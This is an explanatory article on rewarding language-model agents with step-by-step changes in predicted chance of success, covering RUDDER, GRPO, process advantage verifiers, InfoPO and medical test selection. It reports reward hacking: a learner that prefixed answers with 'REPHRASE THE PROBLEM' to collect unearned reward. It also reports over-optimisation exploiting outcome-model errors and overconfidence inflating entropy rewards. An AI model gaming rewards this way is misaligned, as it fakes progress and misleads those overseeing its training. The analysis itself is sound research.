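# Using predicted changes in outcome probability as a reward: how errors reach value estimates, and what happens when the estimate is optimised

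## How a predicted change in the chance of success becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that has brought more reward, without being shown the correct action. Developers use it to train large language models to solve mathematical problems, write code and search the web. Increasingly, the only reward in this training comes at the end, when a checker marks the final answer right or wrong, so the steps before the answer get no feedback of their own.

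One remedy is to train a second model to predict the probability that an unfinished attempt will end in success. The reward for each step is the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it. Errors in the predictions cause problems, which grow as thousands of training updates favour whatever makes the predictions rise.

### One attempt in four steps

Suppose a language model with a search tool is asked how many years apart two bridges opened. In the first step, it searches for the older bridge and finds its opening date. In the second, it misspells the name of the newer bridge and gets an unrelated page. In the third, it corrects the spelling and opens the right page, which gives one opening date for rail traffic and another for road traffic. In the fourth, it picks one of these dates, subtracts and gives the correct answer.

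The *state* at any moment consists of the question, the searches made so far and the pages they returned. An *action* is whatever the model does next. The *policy* is the rule that chooses each action, which here is the language model itself. The model draws its words at random from a range of likely ones, so its attempts at the same question differ. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. The only reward comes from the checker, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

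A learner that chased only the next reward would often do badly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the case of a drone that serves mobile-network users on a low battery: hovering over a crowd earns the most right now, while flying off to recharge earns more over the whole mission. What a learner should maximise is therefore the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step to the end. For a rollout of four steps, measured from the start, it is

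$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4.$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step after the first. In the bridge example the single reward arrives after the fourth step, so the return from the start is γ³, which is 0.729 if γ is 0.9 and 1 if γ is 1.

Each rollout has its own return. The *value* of a state is the expected return over all the ways the policy might continue from there. With one final reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting, value is the probability that the policy will succeed, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the model attempted the bridge question 1,000 times and got it right 200 times, the value of the starting state would be 0.20. The same state would have a higher value under a policy that searched better.

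The last term is *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Under the same two conditions, Gao and colleagues show, the advantage of an action equals the expected change in the probability of success that it brings about:

$$A(s_t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\;\big|\;s_t,\,a_t=a\,\big]$$

This identity is the main reason to think that rewarding changes in predicted success could work. Standard training algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, so a good estimate of how each step changed the chance of success can serve as their training signal. However, the identity applies to the expected change. The change across a single step also includes luck, since the same search might have returned a worse page on another day.

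### The trouble with a single final reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions deserve credit for an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Gao and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. The agent finds the plate, picks it up and puts it away dirty. The final reward is 0 for the whole attempt, although finding the plate and picking it up were both right.

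Four steps is a small number for a language model. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts the length of a single piece of mathematical reasoning at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents that use tools commonly take 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software-engineering setup, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, with only one verdict at the end.

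Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train on that verdict. It samples several rollouts for the same question and compares each final reward with the group's average. If the policy answers the bridge question correctly one time in five, a correct rollout scores 0.80 above the average. Leaving aside a rescaling by the group's spread, every step in that rollout receives the same 0.80, so the misspelt search gets as much credit as the search that found the right page. If every rollout in the group fails, or every one succeeds, the differences are all zero and the question provides no training signal. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2026) calls this advantage collapse.

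The policy can still learn from final rewards. Over enough rollouts, misspelt searches will turn up more often in failures than in successes, and the policy will drift away from them. But this averaging is slow. If the misspelling lowered the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.30 at one step of one question, separating those probabilities by two standard errors would take about 700 rollouts with the misspelling and 700 without it.

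### The outcome model and its step gains

An *outcome model* predicts the probability that an unfinished attempt will end in success. It is trained on finished attempts, with every partial attempt labelled by the final outcome, and can then make a prediction after each step. The *step gain* is its prediction after a step minus its prediction before it. For the bridge question, suppose the model predicts 0.20 at the start, then 0.35, 0.30 and 0.60 after successive steps.

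| Step | What the agent did | Before | After | Step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the first opening date | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| 2 | Misspelt the second name | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Opened the right page | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| 4 | Gave the correct answer | 0.60 | 1 (actual result) | +0.40 |

The last row uses the actual result for "after" instead of a prediction, because the result is known by then. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards this way in a system called SCALE. A network predicts the chance of success from every unfinished attempt. SCALE uses the true outcome in place of the final prediction, then calculates each action's credit from the difference between neighbouring values.

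The four gains add up to 0.80, which is 1 minus 0.20. The total always equals the last number minus the first, because the intermediate predictions cancel. Each is added in one step and subtracted in the next. Mathematicians call this *telescoping*. If the final answer had been wrong, the last gain would have been −0.60 and the total −0.20.

GRPO would have given the full 0.80 to each of the four steps. Step gains instead divide the 0.80 among the steps, with a negative share for the misspelling because it lowered the predicted chance of success. This division is only as good as the three intermediate predictions, which no checker verifies.

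### From shaped rewards to RUDDER

The idea of rewarding a learner for moving between states is much older than language models. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one can assign every state a number, called its *potential*, and add the change in potential at each step to the ordinary reward without altering which policy is best. This is called reward shaping. It doesn't make the original reward arrive any earlier.

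In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) aimed to move delayed rewards earlier, because delay seriously impairs both classic ways of estimating value. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the next one, so information about a late reward moves back only one step at a time. They prove that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting bias grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo learning avoids that bias by averaging complete returns, but each return includes the noise of everything that happened after the action being evaluated.

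RUDDER uses a watch-repair business to illustrate its solution to delayed rewards. You know what a repaired watch sells for, but not what repair and delivery will cost, and you want to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. If you could add the average delivery cost to the cost of each job at the time of repair, you would have no future costs to predict and would only need to average the costs you observe at that point.

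In the same spirit, RUDDER takes the return of an episode (a complete rollout) and spreads it over the steps, keeping the total for every episode the same. Because no total changes, the best policies do not change either. Many ways of spreading satisfy that condition. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any action, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. They prove that this holds exactly when the expected payment for each step is

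$$q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where *q* is the expected original return after taking an action in a state. The payment is thus a difference between successive predictions of the return. Where success earns 1 and failure 0, it is the change in the probability of success.

If the predicted probability of success is accurate, the expected future reward is zero, even for an agent that is about to succeed. Suppose the prediction before the last step of the bridge example is an accurate 0.60. The answer will be correct six times in ten, giving a reward of +0.40, and wrong four times in ten, giving −0.60, so the average is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. An accurate probability already includes everything foreseeable, so later changes to it must average out to zero. The immediate reward alone, averaged over many visits, therefore gives an action's expected return up to an offset that is the same for every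 action in that state. The advantages are the same as in the original problem, but the long delay between an action and its reward is gone.

This result holds only for a fixed policy and perfect predictions. When the policy improves, its chances of success change and the redistribution has to change too, so RUDDER keeps relearning its predictions during training. When the predictions are wrong, the expected future reward is no longer zero, and a learner that considers only the immediate reward misjudges the value of its actions. The redistributed rewards also depend on both the previous and current states and actions, so the usual value equations don't apply in their standard form.

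In practice, RUDDER's predictions come from an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory forward as it reads a sequence. The LSTM learns from completed episodes to predict the final return at every time step, and the differences between consecutive predictions become the rewards. The first action's reward is the whole first prediction, because there is no earlier one to subtract. RUDDER then adds a correction at the end so that the rewards sum to the actual return. In the running example, the rewards would be 0.35, −0.05, 0.30 and, with the correction included, 0.40. These sum to 1 rather than 0.80. The 0.20 difference is the chance of success before the agent acted, so it doesn't affect comparisons between attempts at the same question.

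A network that sees the final state may be able to predict the return from that state alone, in which case the earlier action that caused the success gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore feed the LSTM the differences between successive states. Prediction errors are a second problem, because a network without memory predicts afresh at each step and every fluctuation in its predictions becomes a spurious reward. An LSTM changes its prediction mainly when it stores something new, so its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, and subtracting each prediction from the next removes much of them. By this argument, a large but steady error can do less damage than a small one that varies from step to step.

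RUDDER learned far faster than the alternatives on three artificial tasks, and its lead grew as the reward was delayed longer, but its inventors had designed those tasks to expose the weaknesses of the rival methods. RUDDER's advantage was smaller in a broader test on 52 Atari games. Adding it to PPO, a standard training algorithm, made learning faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and the final score was higher on 29 and lower on 23. The gains were clearest in games such as Bowling, where the score arrives long after the action that earned it. Its inventors also warned that redistributing reward may introduce spurious reward signals.

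Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* that RUDDER is designed mainly to predict the return accurately, with little consideration of how the reward is then divided. Their method splits an episode in two at any point, learns rewards for the two parts that add up to the episode's return and, like RUDDER, takes differences.

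### The language-model methods

Researchers revived the idea on a larger scale for language models. Zhang counts 69 papers on credit assignment in these models between January 2024 and July 2026. An early one, *Rewarding Progress* (2024), defined the reward for a reasoning step as the change it makes in the probability of a correct final answer. Later methods differ in where they get that probability.

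Wang et al. use no separate outcome model. The correct answer is known during training, so after each turn they measure the probability that the policy itself assigns to that answer and reward the turn by the increase. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) set out the rule in detail in *A$^2$TGPO*. Every turn but the last receives its gain in probability, the last receives the full outcome reward, and the algorithm then rescales all the rewards and sums them with discounting. If the running example's numbers were probabilities of this kind, the rewards before rescaling would be +0.15, −0.05, +0.30 and +1, a total of 1.40. The 0.60 no longer cancels because the last turn receives the full outcome reward rather than a gain.

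*CIGPO* (2026) gets its probabilities from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training, and uses the change in their logarithm, so a rise from 0.03 to 0.06 counts as much as a rise from 0.30 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues use the change in the probability itself and train their predictor alongside the policy. They give the predictor's signal less weight when its recent predictions have been poor.

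An experiment by Gao and colleagues provides the best evidence that such predictions contain useful information about single steps. They used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step the policy proposed four actions. The researchers tried each distinct action in a copy of the environment, scored the resulting states with a trained value network, and carried out the action with the highest score. Without any change to the policy, this method succeeded on 70.4% of tasks, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four proposals. Using the scores only to identify actions that immediately finished the task gave 59.5%, so most of the improvement came from judging intermediate states.

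### Information gain is not curiosity

Several of these papers call their reward "information gain", but the phrase also has an older, different use. Bista lists information gain and curiosity among the ways to make an agent explore. A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for improving its model of the world, whether or not the new knowledge helps with the task. The bonus is largest where the agent's predictions of what will happen next are poor and can still improve.

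Two examples from Gao and colleagues show how much a reward for learning about the environment can differ from step gain. Opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of objects irrelevant to the goal. An agent rewarded for learning about its surroundings would earn a high reward, but its chance of success would not change, so its step gain would be zero. Heating a mug may produce only one line of confirmation, which teaches the agent almost nothing, but satisfy a condition the task requires, in which case the step gain is large. *InfoPO* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean how much an observation changes the agent's next action.

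It is clearer to call a plain difference of probabilities a "step gain" and to reserve "information gain" for a step gain on a logarithmic scale or a fall in uncertainty about the answer. In either sense of "information gain", the information is about how this attempt will turn out.

### Two questions about a fallible model

Outcome models used in practice are often wrong by more than the differences they are supposed to measure. Gao and colleagues compared 195 pairs of competing actions whose estimated chances of success differed. Their value network scored the better action higher in only 57% of them, and the median gap between its two scores was 0.008.

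Suppose the model had predicted 0.50 after the misspelt search, when the true probability was 0.30. The gains would then be +0.15, +0.15, +0.10 and +0.40. They would still total 0.80, but the agent would be rewarded for the misspelling, and the search that corrected it would earn 0.10 instead of 0.30. If every prediction had instead been 0.10 too high, the first three gains would be correct and the final one would be 0.10 too low. Calculating and adding up the rewards in other ways changes where the same errors appear.

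Training makes highly rewarded steps more common, whether they raised the real chance of success or only caused the model to overestimate it. An error that was rare in the first rollouts can therefore become common, and the predicted chance of success can keep rising after the real chance has begun to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

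## Choosing which change to reward

The step gains in the bridge example are changes in a predicted probability of success. A designer could instead reward a rise in the agent's belief in the right answer, or a fall in its uncertainty about the answer. These measures often improve or worsen together, but a step can improve one and worsen another.

### Three measures of the same step

Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability of success after step $t$. Let $b_t(y)$ be the probability that the agent gives to a possible answer $y$ at that point, and let $y^*$ be the right answer. The three candidates are

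$$\text{probability gain} = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

$$\text{log gain} = \ln b_t(y^*) - \ln b_{t-1}(y^*)$$

$$\text{entropy gain} = H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t), \qquad H(b) = -\sum_y b(y)\ln b(y)$$

*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty. It is zero when the agent is certain of one answer and highest when the agent considers every answer equally likely. With natural logarithms, the log gain and the entropy gain are measured in nats.

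Suppose the agent has found the page with two opening dates for the newer bridge, and now gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5. It then reads a careless blog post, and its belief in the right answer falls to 0.1. Assume for now that the agent would answer immediately, choosing each answer with the probability it gives that answer, so its chance of success equals its belief in the right answer. The first row of the table shows the three rewards for reading the blog post, and the other rows show the rewards for other changes of belief.

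| Belief in the right answer | Probability gain | Log gain | Entropy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | −0.40 | −1.61 | +0.37 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.59 | +0.37 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | +0.40 | +1.61 | −0.37 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | +0.01 | +0.69 | −0.04 |

The entropy gain is the same whether the agent becomes confidently right or confidently wrong, and it is negative when the agent discovers a mistake. The log gain always has the right sign here, but it magnifies changes near zero, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 earns more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

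The measures also have different requirements. A probability gain needs a model trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts. A log gain needs the right answer, which is available during training but not afterwards. An entropy gain needs only the agent's own beliefs, so a designer can use it where nobody knows the answer, but it doesn't distinguish changes of mind towards the right answer from changes away from it.

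### What each measure gives on average

Training averages over many attempts, so a reward's average matters as well as its value on one bad page. Suppose the agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, then reads a type of page that supports the right answer nine times in ten. Suppose its beliefs are also *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Its probability for the right answer then rises to 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and falls to 0.1 in the tenth. The average log gain is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.37, and the entropy gain is 0.37 every time.

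The two averages always agree when beliefs are calibrated. Both equal the *mutual information* between the answer and whatever the step reveals, which is the average amount that seeing one tells you about the other:

$$I(Y;O_t\mid h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln b_t(Y)-\ln b_{t-1}(Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_{t-1})-H(b_t)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $O_t$ is what the agent sees and $h_t$ is the history up to that point.

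The two average gains no longer match when the agent is overconfident. Suppose it reads the same pages but jumps to 0.99 each time, although the evidence only justifies 0.9. Its average log gain drops from 0.37 to 0.22, because its rare mistakes now produce much larger losses. Its entropy gain rises from 0.37 to 0.64. A policy trained on entropy gains can therefore increase its reward by trusting its evidence too much, while doing so would reduce the reward of a policy trained on log gains.

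As the last step of the bridge example showed, the probability gain averages zero under the policy it was computed for, if the outcome model is calibrated. This is true even when the agent learns something from the page. If the policy was always going to read the page before answering, its chance of success beforehand was 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, not 0.50. Reading the page then changes that chance by +0.08 nine times in ten and by −0.72 one time in ten, which averages zero.

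The starting figure of 0.50 is the chance of success under a different policy, which stops and answers at once. Measured by that policy's chances, reading the page gains 0.32 on average. Wang et al. and *CIGPO* reward something close to this, since both track the probability the model assigns to the known answer. In both methods, informative turns earn a positive reward on average, even when they are what the policy usually does.

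### InfoPO: rewarding feedback that changes the next action

*InfoPO* applies the logarithmic scale to the agent's next action instead of to the answer. It is designed for assistants whose users leave out details, as in "book me a flight next week". After the user replies to a question, the method calculates the log-probability of the agent's next action twice, once with the reply in view and once with the words "No information found" in its place. The reward for the question is the difference, averaged over the tokens of the action, so the method doesn't need a right answer.

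Two theorems support the method. The first equates the expected reward with the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, given the history. For this to hold, the "no feedback" policy has to be the average of the agent's behaviour over all the replies it might have received. The implementation uses the placeholder, which is a different thing. If $q$ is the policy with the placeholder and $\bar\pi$ is the true average, then for a whole action

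$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A\mid H,O)}{q(A\mid H)}\right] = I(O;A\mid H) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,q)\big]$$

The last term, a *KL divergence*, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so the placeholder can only inflate the reward. The developers tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the average reward stayed within 6.5% of its value with the default. The wording seems to matter little, but none of the four is the average policy that the theorem requires. The proof also uses the log-probability of the whole action, while the implemented reward divides that log-probability by the action's length.

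The second theorem concerns a task in which the user has one of $M$ equally likely intentions and the agent succeeds by identifying it. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent must collect a total expected reward of at least

$$\ln M - h(\delta) - \delta\ln(M-1)$$

where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. With eight intentions and 90% success, the minimum is 1.56 nats. The proof has two steps. An agent that usually names the right intention must have actions that carry a lot of information about it, by a standard result called Fano's inequality. That information can only have reached the actions through the user's feedback. The theorem therefore assumes that the opening request gives nothing away about the intention and that the agent has no other route to it.

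This makes information necessary but not sufficient for success. Suppose the careless blog post raises the agent's probability for the wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent then gives that answer. The log-probability of its action has risen by 0.59, so the reward for reading the post is positive, even though the log-probability of the right answer has fallen by 1.61.

The ablations support this. *InfoPO* normally adds its reward to the ordinary outcome reward, with more weight when all attempts at a task end the same way. Trained this way, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.455 over 13 measures from three sets of interactive tasks. Without the outcome reward, it averaged 0.312, compared with 0.267 before training. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, removing the outcome reward lowered the average from 0.481 to 0.319, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326.

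With the outcome reward in place, the information reward seemed to favour useful questions. Among the tenth of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted requests for a missing detail and 12.4% were generic open questions. Generic questions became much more common when the developers removed the variable weighting.

### Choosing medical tests when nobody knows the diagnosis

A doctor deciding whether to order a blood test does not know the right diagnosis and so cannot calculate a log gain. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *active feature acquisition*. An agent buys measurements one at a time and decides when to stop and make a prediction.

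Li and Oliva (2020), in *Active Feature Acquisition with Generative Surrogate Models*, used a learned model to reward each purchase. Their surrogate model learns how the measurements and the outcome depend on one another, and can predict any of them from whichever others the agent has bought. The reward for buying measurement $x_i$, when the agent already holds $x_o$, is the discounted fall in entropy

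$$H(y\mid x_o) - \gamma\,H(y\mid x_o,x_i)$$

This is reward shaping as Ng and colleagues defined it, with negative entropy as the potential. Their theorem therefore guarantees that the best policy stays the same, provided that the designer also shapes the step at which the agent stops. A penalty for wrong predictions at the end keeps the agent from benefiting from confident mistakes.

Li and Oliva used hospital records to test how well the system predicted which patients would die in hospital. It reached a higher F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) with fewer measurements than earlier methods. On handwritten digits, removing the intermediate rewards made the results clearly worse. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) keeps the same design. *EvoClinician* (2026) defines a test's worth as its entropy gain divided by its cost, though its grader only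 roughly judges whether uncertainty fell.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, object to choosing tests by how much they reduce entropy, because this can favour tests that reinforce a confident but wrong belief. If a sick patient starts with an estimated 2% chance of disease, a useful test that raises the estimate to 50% increases entropy, while a worthless test that leaves it near zero keeps entropy low. Their system, ACTMED, uses a language model to generate plausible results for each available test and estimate the chance of disease after each result. It then picks the test with the largest expected KL divergence between the new and old estimates.

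For calibrated beliefs, the expected KL divergence and the expected entropy gain both equal the mutual information, and Li and Oliva derive one from the other. The two measures can rank tests differently only if the starting belief is not the average of the imagined later beliefs. That may well happen with a language model, so the choice could matter in practice. But KL divergence still gives a positive reward whether the probability rises or falls. In the two-answer example, it gives +0.37 for the fall from 0.5 to 0.1, as entropy does.

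ACTMED chose tests well. The researchers allowed it three tests per patient and ran it on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For hepatitis and diabetes, it was more accurate than random choice, a fixed set of tests, or the language model's own choices, and it also beat the same models given every test result. For kidney disease, nearly every method was close to perfect. The three datasets together cover only about 1,000 patients.

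During training the correct diagnosis is known, so a designer can make the reward depend on whether the model moves toward or away from it. *MedAction* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained with one reward for correct diagnoses and another for useful tests. A test earns credit only if it leaves the model's leading diagnosis no farther from the correct one than before, measured on a map of medical concepts. With this condition, 4.6% of tests led the model away from the correct diagnosis, compared with 15.2% when the model was instead rewarded for ordering the tests in the patient's record.

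### Whose success is the model predicting?

Every predicted chance of success assumes some policy that will finish the attempt. In the blog-post example, the starting figure was 0.50 for a policy that answers at once and 0.82 for one that reads another page first. *Rewarding Progress* calls the policy whose chances are measured the *prover*, and asks which prover gives the most useful rewards to a learner. Its *process advantage verifiers* are models trained to predict a prover's advantage at each step. The learner's reward for a step is

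$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner, $\mu$ is the prover, $Q^\pi$ is the learner's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight.

The obvious prover is the learner itself, but adding its advantages to an outcome reward doesn't change the direction of the expected update. $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ differ only by the value of the state, which is the same for every action there and so has no effect on the expected update. Adding $\alpha A^\pi$ therefore only multiplies the update by $1+\alpha$. This holds for exact advantages and average updates. With a handful of rollouts, a good estimate of each step's advantage could still reduce the noise, which was the original reason for wanting step gains.

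A very strong prover is a poor choice for another reason. If it can solve the problem from anywhere, its chance of success is close to 1 before and after every step, so its gains are close to zero. A very weak prover's gains are also close to zero, because it can't solve the problem from anywhere.

One convenient family of provers makes $K$ attempts to finish from a given point and succeeds if any of them is right. If the learner's chance from that point is $q$, this "best-of-$K$" prover's chance is $1-(1-q)^K$. Applied to the bridge example, and to a much harder question, the formula gives these gains:

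| Learner's chance of success | Learner as prover | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 0.20 to 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.23 | +0.0008 |
| Step 2: 0.35 to 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.00001 |
| Step 3: 0.30 to 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.21 | +0.00001 |
| Harder question: 0.01 to 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.35 |

Best-of-32 is useless on the bridge question but the most informative of the three on the hard one. The right strength depends on how often the learner already succeeds, which changes during training. The choice also affects which steps rank highest. With best-of-4, finding the first date earns slightly more than finding the second, which reverses the learner's own ranking.

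### What the rewards add up to

Rewarding one policy for improving another's chances sounds risky, since the learner might get better at helping the prover without getting better at the task. A result from 2002 by Kakade and Langford, the *performance difference lemma*, rules this out when the advantages are exact and the learner maximises their sum. If $J$ is a policy's success rate, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

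The expectation is over the learner's own attempts. The proof again uses a telescoping sum. On average, the prover's gains over an attempt add up to the actual outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start.

The best-of-4 prover starts the bridge question with a 0.59 chance of success, so a correct attempt earns a total of 0.41 and a wrong one earns −0.59. A learner that succeeds 20% of the time averages −0.39, and one that succeeds 50% of the time averages −0.09. The difference of 0.30 equals the true difference in their success rates. With a weak prover whose starting chance is 0.05, the averages would be 0.15 and 0.45, which also differ by 0.30. Any fixed prover ranks learners exactly as the real outcome does, because $J(\mu)$ does not depend on the learner.

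*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that any policy's advantages can serve as an optimal step reward in this sense, but that the chance of success itself, $Q^\mu$, cannot be relied on in the same way. If each step of the bridge example were rewarded with the chance of success after it, the four rewards would add up to 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 1 = 2.25. An agent that restated the question after step 3 would collect another 0.60 without making any progress, whereas its advantage for that step would be zero.

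*Rewarding Progress* observed this in practice. With $Q^\mu$ in place of $A^\mu$, the learner began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never found better solutions. In theory, an update that compared every possible step from the same state would be the same with either reward, because the two differ by a constant there. But training samples only a few steps from each state, so the learner can come to favour a useless step that gets a positive reward before it has seen a better one.

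Jia and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that step rewards are needed at all. They show that if the data cover the situations the new policy will meet, learning from final outcomes requires more data than learning from true step rewards by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. On this view, any advantage of step rewards comes from weaknesses in current algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes. That factor can still be large for an agent that takes a hundred steps.

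### Choosing a complementary prover

If the sum of a prover's gains ranks policies exactly as the outcome does, as the lemma guarantees, then adding that sum to the outcome reward cannot change the ranking. *Rewarding Progress* instead uses an update that treats the states the learner visits as fixed, so each step is credited with its own prover gain but not with the gains that follow. In the bridge example with best-of-4, the first search would receive 0.23 from the prover even if everything afterwards went wrong. The choice of prover therefore affects what the learner is trained to do, and the lemma's guarantee no longer applies. Trained on these local gains alone, a learner would tend towards whichever step most helps the prover, and could stop improving once it was somewhat better than the prover. The $Q^\pi$ term is included to help it improve beyond that point.

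According to *Rewarding Progress*, a good prover is *complementary* to the learner, meaning that its gains vary widely across the steps the learner might take and do not conflict too much with the learner's own advantages. In the paper's theorem, one update improves the learner by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the prover's gains plus a term for their agreement with the learner's advantages. However, the published proof drops a minus sign, and the bound does not hold when the learner fails from every state. All the learner's advantages are then zero, so by the performance difference lemma, no update that reweights its existing steps can immediately raise its success rate, however much the prover's gains vary across those steps.

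Working directly from the lemma, a small update of size $\eta$ improves the learner by approximately

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)^2 + \alpha\,A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big]$$

The prover contributes only through the second term, which is large when the prover's gains are large and point the same way as the learner's. Variance in the prover's gains doesn't help immediately by itself, but it can help later by steering a learner that never succeeds towards states from which it might learn to finish. The case for complementary provers therefore rests more on exploration and experiments than on the theorem.

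One experiment largely removed prediction error by using almost exact advantages. The researchers trained a small network to produce ten-token sequences containing a hidden five-token pattern, using a prover of adjustable strength. With a well-chosen prover, the network reached 100% success in 350 updates, about ten times as efficiently as with the outcome reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave gains close to zero and did not help.

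The main tests, in 2024, used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. In the search tests, the system kept a set of promising partial solutions, sampled three next steps for each, and used the combined reward to decide which to keep. The baseline generated complete solutions and chose among them with a model trained to judge final answers. Search with the combined reward was over 8% more accurate and used 1.5 to 5 times less computation. For the 2B model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27B model did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself.

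The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 2B and 9B models that had already been fine-tuned on their own correct solutions. The combined reward raised accuracy by 11% for the 2B model and 15% for the 9B model, over 7% better than training on outcomes alone. It also reached the same accuracy as outcome-only training with about a sixth as many samples. The 2B model was the best prover for both learners. Each learner surpassed its prover within a few updates, but the fixed prover's gains continued to help. The researchers expected that updating the prover during training would help more, but could not run that experiment.

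## Building the outcome model and measuring its error

The bridge example assumed its probabilities, but a designer has to estimate them, usually in one of two ways. The first is to let the policy finish the same partial attempt many times, count the right answers and train a separate outcome model on the counts. This measures the chance of success directly, but it takes a lot of computation and the counts are noisy. The second is to read off the probability that the policy itself gives to the known answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but it measures something slightly different from the chance of success, and the policy can influence that probability.

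### Labels from repeated completions

To estimate the chance of success after the misspelt search, a designer can copy the attempt at that point, let the policy finish it $n$ times and take the fraction of right answers. If the true chance is $p$, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ at 0.5 and 16 completions, the standard error of the estimate is 0.125. A step gain is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times larger, or about 0.18. If the real gain is 0.05, the measured gain has the wrong sign about a third of the time and is exactly zero about one time in seven. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes about 200 completions per state, and the error is then still as large as the gain.

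Large gains are much easier to measure than small ones, as the bridge example shows:

| Step | True gain | Standard error with 16 completions | Completions per state to make the gain two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.15 | 0.16 | 69 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 700 |
| 3 | +0.30 | 0.17 | 20 |
| 4 | +0.40 | 0.12 | 6 |

The last step needs the fewest because the checker supplies the result exactly, which leaves only one probability to estimate.

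Measuring every step this way during training would take a great deal of computation. At 200 completions per state, one update on 256 attempts, each with three unfinished states, would require 153,600 completions. Wang et al. give this trade-off between noise and computation as a reason to avoid the approach altogether.

An outcome model needs fewer completions per state because it shares information between states. The labels are noisy but correct on average. Training a network to minimise squared error pushes it to predict the average label for states of a given kind, which is their true chance of success. One completion per state is enough in principle, provided there are many similar states. For a fixed budget of completions, sampling a few from each of many states will usually train the network better than sampling hundreds from each of a few.

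However, the averaging works only across states that the network treats as similar. If the network doesn't distinguish a misspelt search from a correct one, it predicts the same intermediate probability after both, and the rewards don't reflect the difference.

More data does not remove errors that come from how the designer defines the labels. Suppose the label is "yes" if any of the 16 completions succeeds. A state with a 5% chance of success gets a "yes" 56% of the time, and one with a 30% chance gets it 99.7% of the time. The model would learn the chances of a best-of-16 prover instead of the policy's own. Logarithmic gains are a problem when success is rare. If the true chance is 1%, all 16 completions fail 85% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

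### How accurate are trained step scorers?

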